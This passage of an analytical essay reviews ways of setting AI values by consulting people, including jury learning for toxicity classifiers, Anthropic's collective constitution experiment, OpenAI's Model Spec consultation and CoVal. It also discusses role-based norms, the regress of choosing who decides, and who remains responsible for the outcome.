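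Suppose six jurors from one group would each rate a comment 0.5, and six from another would rate it 1.3. The average is 0.9, so the comment stays up. If the customer gives two of the first group's seats to the second, the average rises to 1.03 and the comment is classified as toxic. The tool can search for the smallest such change that reverses a verdict. A customer can use the result to check how much the verdict depends on the jury, but could also use it to rig the jury to get the verdict they want.

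The predictions were fairly good. Gordon and colleagues trained the tool on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people. On new comments, its predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating annotators as individuals.

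The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could use 16 of the results. Compared with the original data, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, who were very rare in that data. On average, the juries reversed the standard classifier's verdict on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about those comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

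Some of those reversals probably came from the new prediction method and not from the juries. When the researchers had both methods predict the average rating of ten annotators who weren't hand-picked, the errors were 0.27 and 0.41, so the methods would disagree about some comments whoever was on the jury. Separating the two effects would require running the new method with a jury that mirrors the original data, and Gordon and colleagues don't report that. The moderators were also an unusual group. All were under 35, and nearly all worked on Discord, a chat platform.

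Coyne counts jury learning as an example of giving annotators authority, though it seems to fail Coyne's test. A jury that the customer picks, and can replace after seeing the verdict, need not be representative, and its verdict is not binding. The arrangement works best where the customer is accountable to the people affected, as a moderator is when members can leave for another forum. It would work badly if an employer chose the jury for software that screens complaints from staff.

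Gordon and colleagues suggest two safeguards. Organisations should publish the make-up of their juries so that people can object to it, as lawyers in American courts can when the other side removes a juror for an improper reason. They should also let anyone try out other juries to see which verdicts would change.

### Asking the public

Two companies have asked members of the public what their models should do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models.

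| | Anthropic's experiment | OpenAI's consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| What they judged | General rules, many of which they wrote | Four ready-made answers to each prompt |
| Who turned this into rules | The researchers | Researchers and AI models |
| Who could reject a popular idea | The researchers, as moderators | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
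| What changed | An experimental model | Some wording in the Model Spec |

In Anthropic's experiment, participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles, and participants wrote 1,127 more. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant statements, 275 remained. One of the removed statements said that the AI should report illegal activity. The researchers removed it because the model had no means of reporting anything, but the public didn't get to vote on it.

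The researchers chose among the rest using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that does. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with one statement, and 86% of each group agrees with another, both statements have about 86% support overall, but the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have qualified.

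*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This description isn't entirely fair, because the scoring protects the smaller of the two groups, but it is accurate for minorities that the software doesn't identify. If 5% of each group object to a rule and everyone else accepts it, the rule scores 0.90 and gets in easily, however much it would harm the objectors.

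The cut-off itself came from Anthropic's own list of principles. That list contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They say there was no true reference point, and they wanted the two lists to be comparable. They then merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained two models that differed only in which list they followed. In this method, called constitutional AI, a model compares answers by applying written principles, in place of human annotators. (Both models still learned to be helpful from the same human feedback.)

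About half the ideas on the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it relied less on stereotypes than the model trained on Anthropic's list in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. People who compared them found them about equally helpful but rated Anthropic's slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while Anthropic's declined to answer.

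The public's principles probably changed the model's behaviour, with little downside. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, and they trained only one model on each list. They also did not specify how to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, someone who votes for both honesty and kindness has not said which should take priority when a friend asks about a bad haircut.

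OpenAI asked about particular cases instead. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI admits, the model had already been trained on human preference data. Its rankings may have matched people's because of that training and not because the Model Spec reflects their preferences.

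Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. OpenAI did not adopt two other ideas that many participants supported. It judged tailoring political content to particular audiences too risky because this could enable mass political targeting, and it put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards.

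Those decisions may well have been right. Participants judged single answers, and nobody had asked them to consider what would happen if a campaign sent ten million tailored messages. But the participants were advising OpenAI, which could reject their advice and did. OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change the more fundamental rules, and that it didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

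*CoVal*, a January 2026 follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), kept more of the disagreement. They published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants wrote or rated, covering 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer should leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. The full dataset includes both. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt and, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge, tends to reflect the dominant views.

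In a test, 982 people, some of them new, preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time. The full and short versions of the criteria ranked answers the same way about 90% of the time, so shortening them made little difference to the scores, but the short version doesn't show whose views lost out. The researchers stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and publishing them doesn't commit the company to following them.

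### Agreeing on rules for each role

All these methods look for one set of judgments that a model can follow everywhere. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* instead proposes many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role. Everyone with a stake in a role would negotiate its norms. In the town divided over closing its high street to cars, supporters and opponents may never agree on what a chatbot should say about it. They could still agree that the council's information service should present both cases fairly, and that a campaign's writing assistant may argue for one side.

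Norms for a role can also differ from what people want at a given moment. A student with an essay due tomorrow would like her AI tutor to write it, but she may agree that a tutor shouldn't. An annotator may choose the finished essay when asked which answer she prefers, but choose the answer that helps the student plan when asked which one a good tutor would give. The paper argues that current methods mix up these two kinds of judgment.

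The proposal has less evidence behind it than the others. The paper is presented as a critical review and a research agenda, not as a decisive argument. The hardest cases are general-purpose assistants, because a single assistant can be a tutor, a campaigner and an information service within an hour, so no one role's norms fit it.

Negotiation favours the status quo if everyone must agree. Until teachers, parents and students agree on norms for the tutor, it will carry on as it does now, so anyone who likes its present behaviour gains by holding out. A deadline after which some other rule takes effect would help, but the parties would then bargain with that rule in mind. If the company decides whenever talks fail, for example, it has little reason to make concessions.

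### Choosing who chooses

Each of these answers depends on an earlier decision. Someone sorted the questions, let the customer pick the jury, invited the 1,002 Americans or drew up the list of people with a stake. That decision is also a value judgment, and if another group makes it, someone has to choose that group. Under Coyne's recommendation, the developer, experts or the public could decide how to weigh one quality against another, so someone still has to choose which of them decides.

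A vote can't settle the matter by itself, because the town's residents need a rule for deciding the outcome before they vote. Suppose 60 of them want a simple majority to decide what the chatbot says, and 40 want to require two-thirds. The 60 can adopt majority voting if a simple majority is enough to choose the rule, but not if choosing it takes two-thirds.

One reply is that people can agree on a fair procedure more easily than on outcomes. Huang and colleagues cite Gabriel's version, in which designers use a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage to look for principles that people widely regard as fair. People who dislike the result may then still accept it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Participants agreed to a surprising extent, with one side ahead by 75 percentage points on the median statement. But they were voting on rules for the AI, and many were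 as general as "AI should be respectful". The published results don't show whether participants thought the procedure was fair.

People also judge a procedure by what they expect it to produce. The 60% of the town who support closing the high street have an obvious reason to favour a majority vote, and the shopkeepers have one to want a veto. Agreeing on a procedure should be easier when it will decide many questions over several years, because few people can then predict which side they will usually be on. Coyne makes a similar point that losers have more reason to accept majority rule when they have other chances to win. A group that loses every time has little reason to accept it.

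A second reply is that the first choice doesn't have to be beyond criticism as long as people can challenge and change it. In practice, this makes a bad start less damaging. An unrepresentative panel that must publish its membership and face a new selection every year is easier to correct than a better panel that nobody can replace. The logical regress remains, however, because, as Baum observed, a process can revise its rules only by using the rules it already has.

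By this standard, the two companies' consultations did some things well. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and their code, so anyone can change the cut-off and see which principles would have qualified. OpenAI also released its data, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for revising individual rules. But a critic who finds a mistake can only publish it and hope the company responds. Neither consultation gave participants a way to make the company reconsider, or an independent body to hear their complaints.

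Some people would therefore move the decision outside the companies. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that whether AI should identify bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and shouldn't depend on one chief executive's moral courage. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Voters can remove a legislature, and no AI company wrote its rules, but its power has legal limits. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that an American law dictating what an AI constitution says would raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

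Somebody would still have to convene the assembly or elect the legislature, so the regress remains, but some starting points are better than others. A company that draws its panel by a published lottery has less room to favour itself than one that picks the members, even though both chose a method. That difference hardly matters for a chatbot's tone, which the developer can just decide. It matters much more when the company has a stake in the answer, such as whether the chatbot should encourage people to keep talking to it.

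### Who answers for the result

Consultation can make it harder to see who is responsible. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use jury learning to avoid taking a position and to escape blame for its decisions. If someone complains about a deleted post, the platform can say that a diverse jury found it toxic, although the platform chose the jury, the comments it ruled on and the weight its verdict carried. Coyne worries about this misattribution, which is more tempting when the public seems to have made the decision.

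Asking who could have stopped a decision helps show who is responsible for it. OpenAI could have rejected any proposal from its consultation, so it is as responsible for the changes it adopted as for the ones it turned down. Anthropic's researchers are likewise responsible for their choice of 95 ideas. Participants who spent half an hour ranking answers don't share the blame if a model later does harm.

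Responsibility is harder to assign when a company actually binds itself to a panel's decisions. Coyne notes that this spreads responsibility, and that keeping it with the developer may be better if otherwise nobody would be responsible. A panel of randomly chosen citizens can't repair a model or compensate a victim. But authority and liability don't have to go together. A builder who must follow a planning committee's design is still liable if the roof falls in. Likewise, a company can accept a panel's rules and remain liable for how its model carries them out. If a rule is itself harmful, the company should be able to refuse it, provided it publicly explains why.
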